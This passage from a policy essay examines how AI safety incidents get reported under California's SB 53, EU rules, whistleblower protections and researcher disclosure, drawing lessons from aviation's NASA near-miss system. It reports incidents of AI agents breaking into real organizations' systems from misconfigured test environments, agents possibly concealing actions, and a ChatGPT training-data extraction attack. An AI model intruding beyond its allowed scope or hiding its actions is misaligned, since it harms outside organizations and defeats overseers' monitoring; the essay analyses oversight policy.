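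A deadline could have mattered most in the Medicare breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency after recording the breach. Had the breach been reportable, OpenAI would have missed California's deadline by two weeks and New York's by nearly four weeks. But under SB 53 these reports go to Cal OES, and the developer does not have to tell the organization its agents broke into. Australia would have learned of the breach sooner only if someone in California had decided to pass the report on.

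### How many reports companies have filed

California has not published any figures on how many reports Cal OES has received, who sent them or whether they led to action. The first annual summary is due after January 1, 2027. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the EU has not released a count of incident reports about general-purpose models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

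A low number in the first summary could mean that few incidents met the definition, that companies missed incidents, or that they chose not to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

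The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but companies may have trade secrets removed first, CalMatters (2025) reported. It makes sense to hide some details, such as an unpatched flaw that attackers could use. But other developers can't use anonymous yearly totals to work out what to look for in their own records.

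An Anthropic manager testified at the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) that her company responded to OpenAI's public announcement by reviewing 141,000 of its own test logs. The company found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). A confidential report to Cal OES would probably not have prompted that review.

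### What members of the public can report

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California through the online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The center also coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks, so its staff should understand a report about a hacked server better than the staff of a general tip line would.

But the law requires Cal OES to review reports from developers ("shall") and merely permits it to review those from everyone else ("may"). Cal OES also has no duty to tell people what happened to their reports.

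The form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. An outsider often can't provide the last two. RubyGems staff noticed the attack on their library quickly, but they didn't know that an AI system was behind it, let alone one running inside OpenAI. A user whose coding agent has deleted a folder knows much more about what happened, but that event falls far below California's threshold.

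Outsiders can do more with documents that companies have to publish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group could make a specific complaint because it could compare the published framework with OpenAI's description of the release.

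### Protection for employees

Employees can see incidents that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish "covered" employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

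Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month on the investigation, and must share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. Police who sent reports to fusion centers rarely had a right to this much feedback. If an OpenAI employee had reported the message board this way, regular updates to directors might have brought it to the leadership's attention before July.

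However, the protection covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed it, and the legislature's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. The law now protects only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a network technician who noticed agents scanning the company's servers might not.

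California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. This protection may not reassure someone who has seen an alarming event but is unsure whether it broke any law. If OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, not reporting it would not have violated SB 53's reporting rule. An employee would need to know a lot about the law to judge which kind of protection applied.

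The EU protects a wider group, including contractors and job applicants, under its whistleblower directive, which applies to reports of AI Act violations from August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports that lets its staff reply to whistleblowers and ask them questions.

### Channels for researchers who find flaws

Independent researchers often find problems in AI systems before anyone is hurt. In 2023 a group discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as is customary in computer security.

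Many researchers have no such clear way to report a flaw. A company's terms of service may forbid the tests needed to find one, so a researcher risks a banned account or a lawsuit. Programs that pay for reports of software bugs often exclude problems with a model's behavior. If the same trick works on models from several companies, the researcher has to find the right contact at each company.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers describe flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who tested in good faith. A shared center would pass each report to every developer whose system might be affected.

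The form would ask how to reproduce the problem, which makes these reports much easier to check than most tips. An engineer can try the prompt and see whether the model produces the forbidden answer. But many flaws appear only some of the time, and companies may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The reports would also identify weaknesses in models rather than the people exploiting them, so a report could show that a model gives dangerous instructions about a toxin, but not that someone has followed them.

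### How aviation collects reports of near misses

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes and close calls, while other investigators handle accidents. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a controller's instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

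The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The process works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
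2. At least two analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read it. They may call the reporter to ask what happened.
3. If the hazard is urgent, staff send an alert to someone who can fix it, such as an airport or aircraft manufacturer.
4. Staff remove names and other identifying details, then add selected reports to a public database.
5. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, tells pilots and other aviation workers what others have learned.

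The FAA also generally won't fine people who report an unintentional violation or suspend their licenses, provided they file within ten days and haven't been found in violation during the previous five years. It may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system has received roughly two million reports since 1976, and lately around 100,000 a year. That is about 400 per working day, so analysts read them quickly at first and examine only some in depth. A single precise report of a confusing runway sign can still be valuable, because someone can go and check the sign.

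There is good evidence that the reports lead people to fix particular hazards, but it is much harder to show how many crashes they have prevented. Fatal airline accidents in the US have become far rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines also improved training and installed equipment that warns crews about nearby planes and terrain. The FAA required terrain-warning equipment on large airliners after the TWA crash, so its effect is especially hard to separate from that of the reports. Nobody ran a similar aviation system without confidential reporting for comparison.

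The number of reports can't measure safety either. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and don't represent all incidents. Pilots have more reason to file when a controller noticed their error, because they are then more likely to need the immunity that filing gives them. A rise in reports about one airport might reflect greater danger, more traffic or a newsletter reminding pilots to file.

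### What would carry over to AI

For AI, the aviation design seems best suited to accidents during testing and ordinary use. An engineer who discovers that a test environment was connected to the internet has something specific to report, and engineers at other companies can check for the same mistake. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A separate channel for near misses could supply some of that information without turning every near miss into a legal case.

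Fear of punishment is a bigger obstacle for AI companies. Cal OES can pass a developer's report to other state agencies, and SB 53 gives the developer no immunity for what it admits. A cautious lawyer may therefore recommend a narrow reading of "critical safety incident", especially when the fine for failing to report is at most $1 million. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report, but the law's penalty section doesn't apply to them. California's high reporting threshold and low fine are more likely to produce too few reports than the over-reporting that large fines may cause among banks.

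Immunity would need limits. Aviation rules protect individuals who make honest mistakes, and a similar rule could protect an AI engineer who misconfigured a test. A company that kept running the test after several warnings has a weaker claim to immunity. Even with immunity, the company should still have to tell a hospital or government agency if its AI agents took data from them.

Anonymity would be difficult too, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar planes. Readers could easily guess who had filed a report about 1,200 agents and an improvised message board. The operator might have to withhold the scale or date, but publishing the technical cause would still give other developers enough information to search their logs.

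Aviation reporting also depends on people who want to avoid the danger. Pilots share the risk of a crash, and hazards such as a confusing runway sign aren't deliberately concealed. But a person using AI to plan an attack will not report himself, and an AI agent may conceal what it has done. Confidential reporting can collect what employees notice, but it can't replace monitoring for misuse or concealment.
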